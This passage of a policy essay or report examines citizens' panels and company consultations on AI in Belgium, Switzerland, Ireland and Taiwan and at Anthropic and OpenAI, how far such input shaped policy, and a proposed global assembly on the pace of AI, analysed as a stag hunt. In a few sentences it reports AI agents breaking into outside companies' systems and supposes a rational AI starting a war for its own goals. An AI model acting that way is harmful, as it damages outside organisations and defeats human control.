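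This comparison also favours cases that influenced policy. The 14-day limit is famous because it became law and other countries copied it, while a committee whose report nobody read would be unlikely to appear here. Many accounts come from organisers, sponsors or campaigners, who may be honest but still pay more attention to recommendations that became policy than to those that did not.

Researchers could learn more about a citizens' panel's influence if they prepared before it met. Officials could write down what they expected to decide, and why, and deposit the document with an auditor, who would publish it after the panel had reported and the government had acted. If the officials had planned to approve a technology unconditionally but then imposed the panel's conditions, the panel would have a good claim to some of the credit, unless new evidence had arrived in the meantime. Officials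 might write a vague forecast to protect themselves, so the auditor would have to insist on a definite answer.

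## Citizens' panels and company consultations on AI

In 2024 and 2025, groups of citizens in four countries met to discuss what should happen with AI. Belgium's foreign ministry organised a panel while the country held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. IPPOSI, an Irish platform for patient organisations, science and industry, ran a jury on AI in healthcare. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned an online deliberative poll. Anthropic and OpenAI asked people how AI systems should behave, as did Meta in its forums with Stanford.

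| | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland | Ireland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 | 24 | 447 |
| When | February–April 2024 | November 2025 | September–December 2024 | 23 March 2024 |
| Time | Three weekends | Two weekends | Six online sessions and a weekend | One afternoon |
| Invitation | 16,200 letters | 7,000 letters | Open call | 200,000 text messages |
| People who came forward | 1,170 | 177 | 371 full applications | 1,760 valid replies |
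| Result | Nine key messages | 20 proposals | 25 recommendations | Survey before and after |

### Who took part

The Belgian organisers tried to widen the group of people willing to take part, since a lottery can only choose among those people. According to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), they aimed half of their letters at people in less favourable socioeconomic circumstances, who are less likely to accept. They also paid each member €320, arranged childcare and let everyone speak their own language. All 60 members came at the start, and only three dropped out. The panel did not mirror the population, partly because the organisers wanted a third of the members to be aged 16 to 25, the group that would be voting in a European election for the first time. In the final panel, 38% of members were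 under 25.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually good figures on who volunteered for a Swiss panel. Of the 7,000 people invited, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing to give up four days. Among those 177, 49% had a university-level education, compared with 44% of all respondents, and 7% placed themselves well to the right politically, compared with 11%. A weighted lottery then reduced the share of graduates to 37.5%. But the organisers could not make the same comparison for the 6,266 people who never replied. They suspect that the technical subject put off some people who felt they knew too little about AI, and those people may well have different worries.

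Any adult living in Ireland could apply to join its citizens' jury on AI in healthcare, the broadcaster RTÉ reported, so the lottery drew only from people who had already heard about the jury and wanted to join it. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) explains that the organisers used census data to balance the 24 jurors by age, gender, location, ethnicity and education. The jurors were still more interested in AI or healthcare than most people are.

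Taiwan's sample was much larger but very well educated. About 88% of participants had been to college, according to the evaluation in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. Fewer than 1% of text messages had led to a valid reply.

### Why 40 people cannot serve as a poll

The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* describes the 24 jurors as "representative of the population of Ireland". They may have matched the population in age and education, but a group of 24 can give only a very rough estimate of how many people hold a given view.

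By the formula used for polls, the margin of error for 40 people is

98 / √40 ≈ 15 points.

Suppose exactly half of the adults in French-speaking Switzerland wanted a new federal office for AI. Chance alone could easily produce a 40-member assembly with 14 supporters or with 26, and the press would report a clear defeat or a clear victory. The margin of error is about 13 points for 60 people and 20 points for 24. These figures assume that members were chosen purely by lottery, which was not true of any of the panels. They also assume that members answer independently of one another, which they no longer do after four days of discussion.

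Small panels are better at bringing out minority views than at measuring how common they are. If 5% of the population hold a view, the chance that at least one of 40 randomly chosen people holds it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Among 24 people it is 71%. So if one person in 20 shared Leila's objection about consent, a panel would have a good chance of including someone who held it. The other members would have to answer that person, whereas a poll would only count them in a percentage.

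### What the members heard

The Belgian organisers began with demonstrations rather than a lecture on AI, because any lecture would have steered members towards particular issues. On the first day, members saw 15 applications demonstrated, in areas such as health, defence and the media, and wrote down their questions. Experts answered them the next day. Members chose the themes for the second weekend, and speakers responded to what members had said.

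The organisers also left out how AI and its components work, on the grounds that the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". The members seem to have wanted more technical material, since their report says that people should understand AI "as a system", including where the data comes from and how training works, in order to be critical of it. Without that material, people also cannot properly discuss some policy questions, such as whether an inspector could detect a dangerous ability before a company released a model.

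The Swiss organisers, by contrast, had Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, begin with an introduction to the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, and Swiss projects. Two members of parliament, from the Centre party and the Greens, then discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. On the second day Salathé spoke again, along with Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++.

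Taiwanese participants had the least time. They received a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, watched two videos of about four and a half minutes, and discussed the proposals in groups of ten. Eight experts answered the questions the groups considered most important.

None of the programmes describes a session devoted to philosophy. The Irish jury came closest, since its witnesses included experts on ethics. In Belgium, the list of speakers and people consulted includes Ann-Katrien Oimann, a philosopher who has written about responsibility for autonomous weapons, but the report does not specify whether she addressed the panel. The panel's members chose ethics as one of six themes that ran through their discussions, and had to work out for themselves what it covered.

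### What the panels recommended

All three smaller panels wanted humans to remain in charge. The Irish jury's fundamental belief was that AI in healthcare "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them". Members of the Belgian panel wrote that AI must help people without replacing them, and the Swiss assembly adopted the motto "AI, good servant, bad master".

The practical proposals varied more. The Belgian panel wanted Europe to:

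- treat deepfakes as a high risk under the AI Act, which in its view rates them too low;
- invest more in its own AI companies and research, and avoid monopolies;
- count the environmental costs of AI systems, weighing them against the benefits to society;
- keep doctors involved throughout any medical decision that uses AI, and keep humans responsible in war;
- take the lead on global agreements about AI.

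On the last point, members cited the treaties on nuclear weapons and landmines. They thought a few willing countries could begin and others could join later. They also recognised that an agreement might slow Europe down and help its rivals. They asked for "a balance" but did not say how much speed Europe should give up. The AI companies' employees raised the same concern about rivals two years later.

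Swiss members asked for a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. They also wanted secure funding for AI research, with possible recipients including EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to develop. EPFL's AI centre organised and partly funded the assembly, and its co-director was the main speaker, so this recommendation needs more scrutiny than the others. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This is reassuring about the staff's conduct, but members could not easily notice if nobody presented a relevant argument, such as that the money would do more good elsewhere.

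The Irish jury wanted a statutory regulator, a separate commissioner to handle complaints, and a national strategy. TechCentral.ie's *Citizens’ jury calls for regulation in AI for healhcare* (2025) reports the jury's view that patients should have the right to know when AI is involved in their care and, where feasible, to choose care without it. The jury also supported automatic enrolment of health data for training AI, according to Silicon Republic's *Citizens’ jury wants an AI healthcare regulator in Ireland* (2025). Patients would therefore have a choice about AI in their care, but their silence would count as agreement to the use of their data. This difference may be justified if one patient's refusal of AI care affects mostly herself, while many refusals of data could make the system worse for everyone. Someone still has to state and defend that premise.

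Jurors voted on a scale from "Love it" to "Loathe it", and a recommendation passed if at least 80% could live with it. With 24 jurors voting, a recommendation needed 20 votes, so any five jurors could block it. iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), a note about one of the jurors, also mentions a minority report. This arrangement is better than the Danish requirement that everyone accept the text, because dissenters did not have to choose between blocking a recommendation and keeping quiet.

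### Taiwan and fraudulent advertisements

The official topic of the Taiwanese event was how large online platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people see online, though it is best known as a deliberation on the narrower issue of fraudulent advertising. The ministry's evaluation links the results to a draft anti-fraud law that would require platforms to keep fraudulent advertisements off their sites and to disclose deepfakes in advertising.

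Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, later described the assembly as a response to scam advertisements. Tang had already made part of this connection days after the event, saying in Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* that participants wanted digital signatures and more oversight of platforms where advertisers use money to gain influence. Tang also said later that over 85% of participants were happy with a bundle of policies and that the rest could live with it. However, the ministry's evaluation reports no vote on a bundle and gives separate figures for each proposal, many of them above 80%.

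After the discussion, 85.3% agreed that platforms should have primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71% must have agreed with both. The organisers had presented self-regulation and government supervision as alternatives, but the survey let people approve of both, so it could not show which one they preferred.

Support fell on most of the proposals, though usually by only a few points. By far the largest fall, from 83% to 56%, was in support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content. Participants may have realised that disclosure could help fraudsters avoid detection, but the evaluation does not give their reasons. Support for suspending AI systems that violate the standards until they pass a review fell from 90% to 83.5%. This proposal was the closest any of the four panels came to a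 pause, and it applied only to systems that had already violated the standards.

### Opinions before and after

Members of these panels generally became more favourable to AI, as participants in the company forums did. On a five-point scale, Belgian members' trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 and their worry fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Swiss members also reported a more favourable view at the end. None of the published results includes a control group, so the panels may not have caused all of these changes.

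The Belgian figures also show that a panel's report can differ from its members' private answers. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, close to the bottom of the scale. Yet the same members approved a chapter on work that included a warning about rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. They may have kept the warning for the sake of those who were still worried, or they may have thought good policy would prevent the danger.

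In Taiwan, the proportion of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on daily life rose 9 points to 76.5%, and the proportion who thought it had a negative impact rose 19 points to 35%. A single question about whether they were for or against AI would not have shown both increases. Participants seem to have learned about both benefits and harms, as they should from a balanced briefing.

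### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic tried using public input to train a chatbot with a method called Constitutional AI. In this method, the company writes a list of principles, the "constitution". During training, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles. It also picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and further training makes answers like the ones it picked more likely.

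*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a written constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than the more common method, in which paid workers choose between answers without stating general rules. Anthropic had written its own constitution, partly from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, it then produced an alternative from the views of about 1,000 American adults. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the experiment, which went roughly like this:

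1. Participants used Polis, an online voting platform. They read short statements about how an AI should behave and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass".
2. They could add statements of their own. Moderators removed those that were hateful, irrelevant or duplicates, and other participants voted on the rest. In all, people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The software compared voting patterns and found two groups of people who tended to vote alike.
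4. It scored each statement by how much support it had in both groups.
5. The organisers kept the statements with high scores, combined similar ones and rewrote them as principles for training.
6. Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own, and compared them.

The score works by multiplication. If A people in a group agree with a statement, out of N who voted on it, the software estimates the group's support as

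(A + 1) / (N + 2)

and multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The extra 1 and 2 matter only when few people have voted. A statement with two votes, both in favour, gets 3/4 rather than a perfect score.

Suppose one group has 600 voters and another has 200. One statement wins 90% of the large group and 30% of the small one, for 75% support overall. A second statement wins 70% of each group, and so 70% overall. Ranking by overall support would put the first, more divisive statement ahead. But its score is about 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, while the second statement's is about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the scores reverse the order.

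*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. The scoring softens this by letting a small group keep out a statement it dislikes, but it protects only groups that the software can detect. If people who share Leila's view of consent make up 5% of each group, her statement scores about 0.0025 and is left out. She would also have had no chance to persuade anyone, because the participants did not talk to one another. In public-engagement terms, the process was a consultation with some unusually good features rather than a deliberation.

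Four of the researchers, two from the Collective Intelligence Project and two from Anthropic, turned the statements into principles, which also gave them considerable influence. If participants had approved the statement "AI should not expose people to risks they have not agreed to," for example, a principle that the model should choose the less risky answer would have kept the concern about risk but dropped the one about agreement. Anthropic published the lists of statements and principles, so outsiders can check for such changes.

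About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version placed more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine characteristics, such as age, religion and disability. Some of the test's questions do not give enough information to answer, such as which of two people of different ages is bad with technology. Relying on a stereotype to answer these questions counts as bias. The models' political leanings were similar.

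The experiment shows that a company can use public input without making its model worse, at least on these tests. It is weaker evidence that the public's principles made the model fairer, because it compared only one pair of models and small differences in training can also affect results. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet examined how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Without such a test, participants can't know whether the rule they voted for had any effect.

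### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 to experiment with democratic ways of deciding "what rules AI systems should follow", within the limits of the law (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The winners included Konya and Schirch's team, which used GPT-4 to turn points of agreement into policy clauses.

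The news site Rappler reports that 85% of participants supported a clause from that project under which a policy should be expanded and regularly updated as new issues arise and AI becomes more capable. Few people seem likely to object to this. High agreement on a clause may reflect a shared value, or people may agree because the clause leaves the difficult choice to someone else.

OpenAI then set up a team, Collective Alignment, to bring public input into the training of its models. In August 2025 OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported that the company had surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. OpenAI found that people largely agreed with the document, and changed parts of it where they did not.

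The survey's design makes broad agreement less surprising. In a later post on its alignment blog, OpenAI says it drew the test cases from principles in the Model Spec that people could plausibly see as matters of opinion, such as upholding fairness and presenting different perspectives. Participants could disagree with how the company applied these principles, but the cases gave them little reason to consider principles missing from the document.

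Participants in OpenAI's survey could write their own criteria for a good answer and rate them from −10 to 10, but no other participant saw them. If one participant raised an important point that everyone else had overlooked, the others had no chance to consider it. On Polis, by contrast, participants voted on each other's statements, which could end up in the constitution.

A survey like this can still improve a product. People noticed cases where they disliked the answers the company's rules produced, and OpenAI acted on some of them. But the public's role in collective alignment ended with the ratings. OpenAI chose the cases, interpreted the disagreements and decided which changes to make, so it would be an exaggeration to call the exercise democratic.

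### Who set the question

| Exercise | Who set the main question | Who chose topics within it | Closest approach to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Foreign ministry and its contractors | Members | Military decisions and global agreements |
| French-speaking Switzerland | EPFL and the University of Geneva | Members, by discussion and vote | A call to limit autonomous decisions by AI |
| Ireland | IPPOSI | IPPOSI, after consulting members, stakeholders and former jurors | None beyond uses in healthcare |
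| Taiwan | Ministry and university | Organisers | Suspending systems that break standards |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Organisers and participants | Rules for how an AI should behave |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI, with criteria from participants | Rules for how its models should behave |

The companies asked how their systems should behave, but not whether they should build more powerful ones. Public bodies asked wider questions, but only IPPOSI asked something close to a yes-or-no question, which was whether Ireland should increase the use of AI in healthcare. An Australian jury in 2023 had an even more open question. Pulse+IT's *AI.Care 2023* reports that it was asked "under what circumstances, if any, should AI be used" to detect or diagnose disease. The words "if any" allowed jurors to answer that it should not be used at all, and they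 are easy for an organiser to add. The jury was part of a bioethics project at the University of Wollongong, which had no AI product to sell.

Belgian and Swiss members chose their own topics, yet neither group proposed anything on superintelligence, human extinction or the moral status of machines, so sponsors' control of the agenda does not fully explain why these subjects are missing. Their absence is especially puzzling in Switzerland, where 63% of the 734 respondents to a survey before the assembly were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Asked to name up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 40% chose preventing uncontrolled AI, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. The assembly said in its preamble that AI may be developing too rapidly "for the pace of politics" and called for limits on autonomous decisions by AI, but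 it did not make loss of control one of its five main issues.

One possible reason is that members had to write proposals for Swiss society and policymakers, and a task force on cybercrime fits that format much better than a danger from models that companies train in California. The published outline of Salathé's introduction does not mention catastrophic risk, so members may have had little information about it. Those who raised it may also have lost the vote when the assembly reduced eight groups of issues to five. In Belgium the organisers had asked what European players should do "over the next five years", which made more distant dangers seem irrelevant. Both panels also finished before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies' systems, so a panel that met today might choose differently.

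### Where philosophical help would have mattered

The Swiss preamble urges people to avoid "humanizing AI", even though AI can imitate human characteristics. Like the European school framework, it treats human-like behaviour in machines as mere imitation. A philosopher might have added the dispute between functionalists and biological naturalists, which both documents leave out.

The Belgian passage on defence has more serious consequences. The panel thought that AI systems, being rational and insensitive to emotions, might sometimes even choose not to enter a conflict if that led to a better outcome. This assumes that a machine that reasons well will aim for peace. If Hume and Bostrom are right that skill in choosing means is compatible with any end, a rational system would avoid a war only if doing so served its goals, whether its makers had given it those goals or it had somehow acquired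 them, and it might start a war for the same reason.

An expert at the third weekend's feedback session could have raised this objection by asking who the outcome would be more favourable for.

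## Whether public deliberation influences decisions on AI

Governments publish their decisions on AI and often the public advice they received, but records of what officials had planned beforehand are harder to find. Those records would help show whether the advice changed anything.

### Tracing comments into policy

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined three government calls for public comment on AI, which were consultations rather than deliberations. Aaronson and Moreno listed everyone who had commented publicly and sorted them into groups. They then searched later reports and speeches for evidence that officials had used the comments.

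| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | A national AI roadmap | A discussion paper on responsible AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February–27 March 2024 | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 1 June–4 August 2023 |
| Comments | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of published comments |
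| Government's answer | Report, July 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 | Interim response, 17 January 2024 |

The three governments' AI consultations drew about one comment for every 50,000 people in Australia, 700,000 in Colombia and 1 million in the United States. The governments did little to attract more. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and people left most of them blank.

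Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments had acknowledged the comments but that none had really changed its policy because of them. The evidence is clearest for Colombia, because its draft can be compared with the final text. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft and no changes marked. It still said that citizens had improved the document, and told the researchers by email that its staff had carefully analysed the contributions.

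In the United States, the head of the agency said in a speech on 21 March that it had "listened to concerns", although people still had six days to comment. According to Aaronson and Moreno, the agency's report does not show how the comments influenced it. The report may still have reflected them, since anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models and it advised against restricting these models for the time being. Officials may have found the comments persuasive or held that view from the start.

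The verdict on Australia seems harsh. Its government held roundtables and an online town hall, answered points from named submissions and matched public concerns to planned measures. After people asked for specialised oversight, it set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards, which operated until September 2024. By a lower standard, this could count as a modest influence on policy.

### Closed forums in the Senate

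Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, and three other senators held nine AI Insight Forums with company heads, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups. Reporters and the public could not watch. Guests at the first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to technology billionaires advising lawmakers behind closed doors. In November 2026, Hickok and Rotenberg urged the next Senate leader to avoid closed-door hearings on AI.

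The forums had a more direct route to policy than the three consultations, because the senators who ran them also wrote the roadmap that followed in May 2024. Privacy may also have made the guests more candid. But the public record consists mainly of participants' written statements, so outsiders cannot compare the discussion with the roadmap. The guests came by invitation rather than by lottery, so any influence they had on the senators would be weak evidence of ordinary citizens' influence.

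### What a minister and two companies did with public input

The boldest claim that a deliberation changed AI policy comes from Taiwan. Tang, the former digital minister, says the government turned proposals from the 2024 assembly into law, and that deepfake scams then fell by more than 94% during 2025. To find out which rules came from the citizens, a researcher would need to compare the draft anti-fraud law with a version from before the assembly. The fall in scams is even harder to attribute to the assembly, because policing and the platforms' own efforts could have contributed.

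AI companies have a mixed record. OpenAI changed its Model Spec in response to its 2025 survey, but Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public constitution did not give the public a lasting role. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore advised OpenAI on its 2023 grants, and she says that programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

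Anthropic has the means to ask more people. In one week in 2025, it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. Landemore concludes that the company lacks "the will" to let the public help write the rules.

### Calls for new bodies

Some campaigners want public deliberation to be a regular part of government. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, though the government doesn't have to convene one. Irish assemblies on other subjects have led to referendums, so the idea has a stronger precedent there than in most countries.

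Citizens' Track on AI is an international campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a Social Science Research Council report, argues that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people it affects help to shape it. In July 2026 the campaign launched the report, held events in Geneva and published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

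The campaign is still at an early stage. In September it was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, and it had only an interim secretariat. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hoped that a global assembly would take up AI, but that assembly was being set up with an initial focus on climate. A place at a UN dialogue would help only if somebody there had to respond. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a similar warning, from essays on online participation under President Obama and in Singapore. According to these essays, online platforms can attract people without giving them real influence unless institutions commit to using the results.

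### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal appeared on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei called for a slower pace. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota had already argued for global democratic governance of AI (Landemore, 2023). The newer essay adds an argument for why an assembly could succeed where promises from chief executives cannot.

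On this account, American companies are racing each other while the United States races China. The companies and American officials use the race with China to justify the domestic one, and their main argument against binding rules is "if we slow down, China wins." Ending the race with China would therefore remove the best excuse for the domestic race.

Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as people often call them. The stag hunt is named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. The stag would feed them all for days. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and goes after a hare only when he no longer trusts the others to stay. The stag represents AI development slow enough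 to be made safe, and the hare represents the lead that one company or country can gain by racing.

In the table below, the American and Chinese governments each either slow down or race. The scores are invented, and the American score comes first.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Washington expects Beijing to slow down, it gets 4 by slowing and 3 by racing, so it should slow. If it expects Beijing to race, it gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing, so it should race. Beijing's position is the same. Either outcome can therefore last, and which one they reach depends on trust. If Washington thinks the probability of Beijing slowing is p, then slowing is better when

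4p > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which is true when p is more than two-thirds. Washington doesn't need to force Beijing to do anything, but it does need to be fairly confident.

Landemore and Tang say that being confident that rivals are keeping to an agreed pace of AI development requires verification and a witness that every party finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-like access, so these evaluators could report whether a company is keeping to the pace. But the companies engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so the evaluators' reports would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. A citizens' assembly could be a more credible witness because it would have no shares in a company and no election to win.

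The assembly could set different speeds for different uses of AI. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records Tang telling a Japanese television programme, two days before the essay appeared, that safe uses such as translation should speed up. Tang would move computing power from the least understood forms of AI to areas known to be safe.

In August, Landemore had described how a global assembly could come about, though its task would be to write a constitution for AI. Companies would first use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft within months. People would then test and correct the draft in an online deliberation. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore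 thinks the UN would be the natural convener.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

If racing alone were worth 5 to either country instead of 3, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Washington would get 5 rather than 4 by racing if Beijing slowed, and still 2 rather than 0 if Beijing raced. It would race even if it were certain that Beijing would slow, so no inspector or witness could help.

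The disagreement is therefore about whether a country would rather lead alone or join a shared slowdown, which depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4, and a lone lead is worth 5 if all goes well and nothing if the race ends in disaster. A government that put the chance of disaster at 30% would value the lead at 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and prefer the slowdown. A government that put it at 10% would value the lead at 4.5 and keep racing. If Washington made one of these estimates and Beijing the other, only one of them would prefer the shared slowdown, as in a stag hunt, and the slowdown would fail.

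Some writers who describe a prisoner's dilemma seem to have the stag hunt in mind. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, argues that both countries presumably see that uncontrollable AI could be catastrophic for them, but that neither trusts the other enough to slow down first. *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, a Chinese-language commentary in World Journal, names mutual trust as the solution. Trust solves a stag hunt, but in a true prisoner's dilemma, a government that trusted its rival to slow down would take the opportunity to race ahead.

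Statements by the American and Chinese governments give Landemore and Tang less support. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. If he meant it, he values the American lead over a shared slowdown. World Journal reports that China has officially dismissed calls for a slowdown as a delaying tactic by American AI companies. This is a sign of distrust, which verification could reduce. The same commentary notes that President Xi has warned of losing control of AI, and Lee thinks Beijing would accept controls to protect social stability. China's preferences may therefore be closer to those in a stag hunt than the United States' are under Trump, though governments also make public statements to improve their bargaining position.

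The stag hunt fits the companies better, because Amodei and Altman have both said they want development to be paced. But David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of technology advisers, suspects them of wanting a cartel, and their investors may value a lead more than they do. The number of companies also makes trust harder. If each of six companies has an independent 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all five of a company's rivals do so is 0.9⁵, or 59%, below the two-thirds needed in the example.

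### Who would obey?

The assembly would also have to be credible in Beijing. The Chinese government would have to let organisers hold a lottery among its citizens, and members from China might not feel free to contradict official policy. Members from any country would depend on evaluators for the facts, because they could not inspect a data centre themselves. They could then judge whether the evidence was good enough to continue, which is a question about the burden of proof.

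Landemore acknowledged in August that a global constitution for AI would not be binding like a treaty. She compared it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, but which campaigners cite and governments harm their reputations by ignoring. She also conceded that many signatories violate the declaration daily. The comparison is discouraging for a decision on the pace of AI development, because the declaration took decades to gain its influence.

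Her stronger answer is that countries refusing to take part would lose diplomatic credibility, favourable supplies of chips and computing power, and access to joint safety research. In the game, such penalties could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by reducing the value of a lone lead from 5 to below 4. But the United States leads in advanced chips and computing power, so other countries would find it hard to impose these penalties on it.

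*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans study AI for three months and then select three constitutions for AI models. To win federal contracts, a company would have to train its models on one of the three. Companies could refuse, but Frazier expects few to give up the contracts. This plan would be much easier to enforce than a global assembly's advice. However, it concerns how models behave rather than how fast companies improve them, and it would have no effect on Chinese companies.

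### Can ordinary people judge in time?

A precedent from Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that ordinary people can judge a new technology. In 1976, the city was divided over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genetic material from different species. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how the city set up a review board of ordinary residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, they allowed the research, with safeguards similar to those that scientists had recommended at a conference the year before.

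Observer also credits the board with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology, although Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway. The case is stronger evidence that lay people can understand a technical dispute. But the city council suspended the riskier experiments while the board worked. A global assembly would need a similar suspension or a lot of luck to finish in time, since Amodei thinks a dangerous swarm of AI agents could appear within a year.

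An assembly could avoid the problem by setting rules before an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that assemblies set limits, let officials act quickly within them, and later review whether the officials acted legitimately. Members might decide, for example, that a company must stop training a model that has attacked outside systems, and may resume only when independent evaluators have explained why the attack happened. Evaluators could apply this rule in hours, without bringing the members back.

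Landemore prefers in-person assemblies but thinks there may not be time to hold them first, so she proposes the consultation through chatbots. This would quickly produce a draft, which would at least exist if time ran out and could be replaced through slower deliberation if there was more time. For a decision on pace, though, the draft would lack the discussion that a hard conflict of values needs.

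### Capture by the organisers

Relying on chatbots would also give AI companies influence over a decision about themselves. Landemore recognises this danger and cites an investigation by The Economist which found that AI models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed, for example by being more secular. She suggests having several models debate to record their disagreements, although a few companies would still control them all. The later human deliberation would check the result, and the UN would ensure that the companies did not own the process.

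She also answers the objection that chatbot users do not represent humanity. Early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. But women in many countries waited more than a century for that correction, and the effects of a mistaken decision about superintelligence might be impossible to correct.

Campaigners can also try to influence an assembly through its speakers. In the forum post *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement*, a supporter suggests that scientists worried about AI safety appear on television or popular YouTube channels, so that members will think of them when asking for speakers. The supporter insists on full transparency, and opponents of a slowdown could do the same, but the side with more money could become better known. Organisers could limit this by reserving equal time for speakers nominated by each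 side, and by inviting someone to speak for positions that neither side represents, such as Leila's objection from consent.

### Elected parliaments

Legislators have a rival claim to decide the pace of AI, because voters chose them and can remove them. Nobody elects the members of a citizens' assembly, and they return to private life when it ends. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for focusing on random selection and deliberation, and argues for more attention to enduring democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A trade union or a political party can keep pressing a government for years after an assembly has ended.

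The new Congress shows the strength and limits of the parliamentary claim. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill, and Wiblin thinks this is probably possible for AI. To override a presidential veto, they would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. He thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, might attract large enough majorities in both parties.

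Even a united Congress would represent only Americans, while a catastrophe could kill people everywhere. Landemore argues that neither Washington nor Beijing alone can decide what AI is for. She still wants governments involved, because only they can give assemblies official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results.

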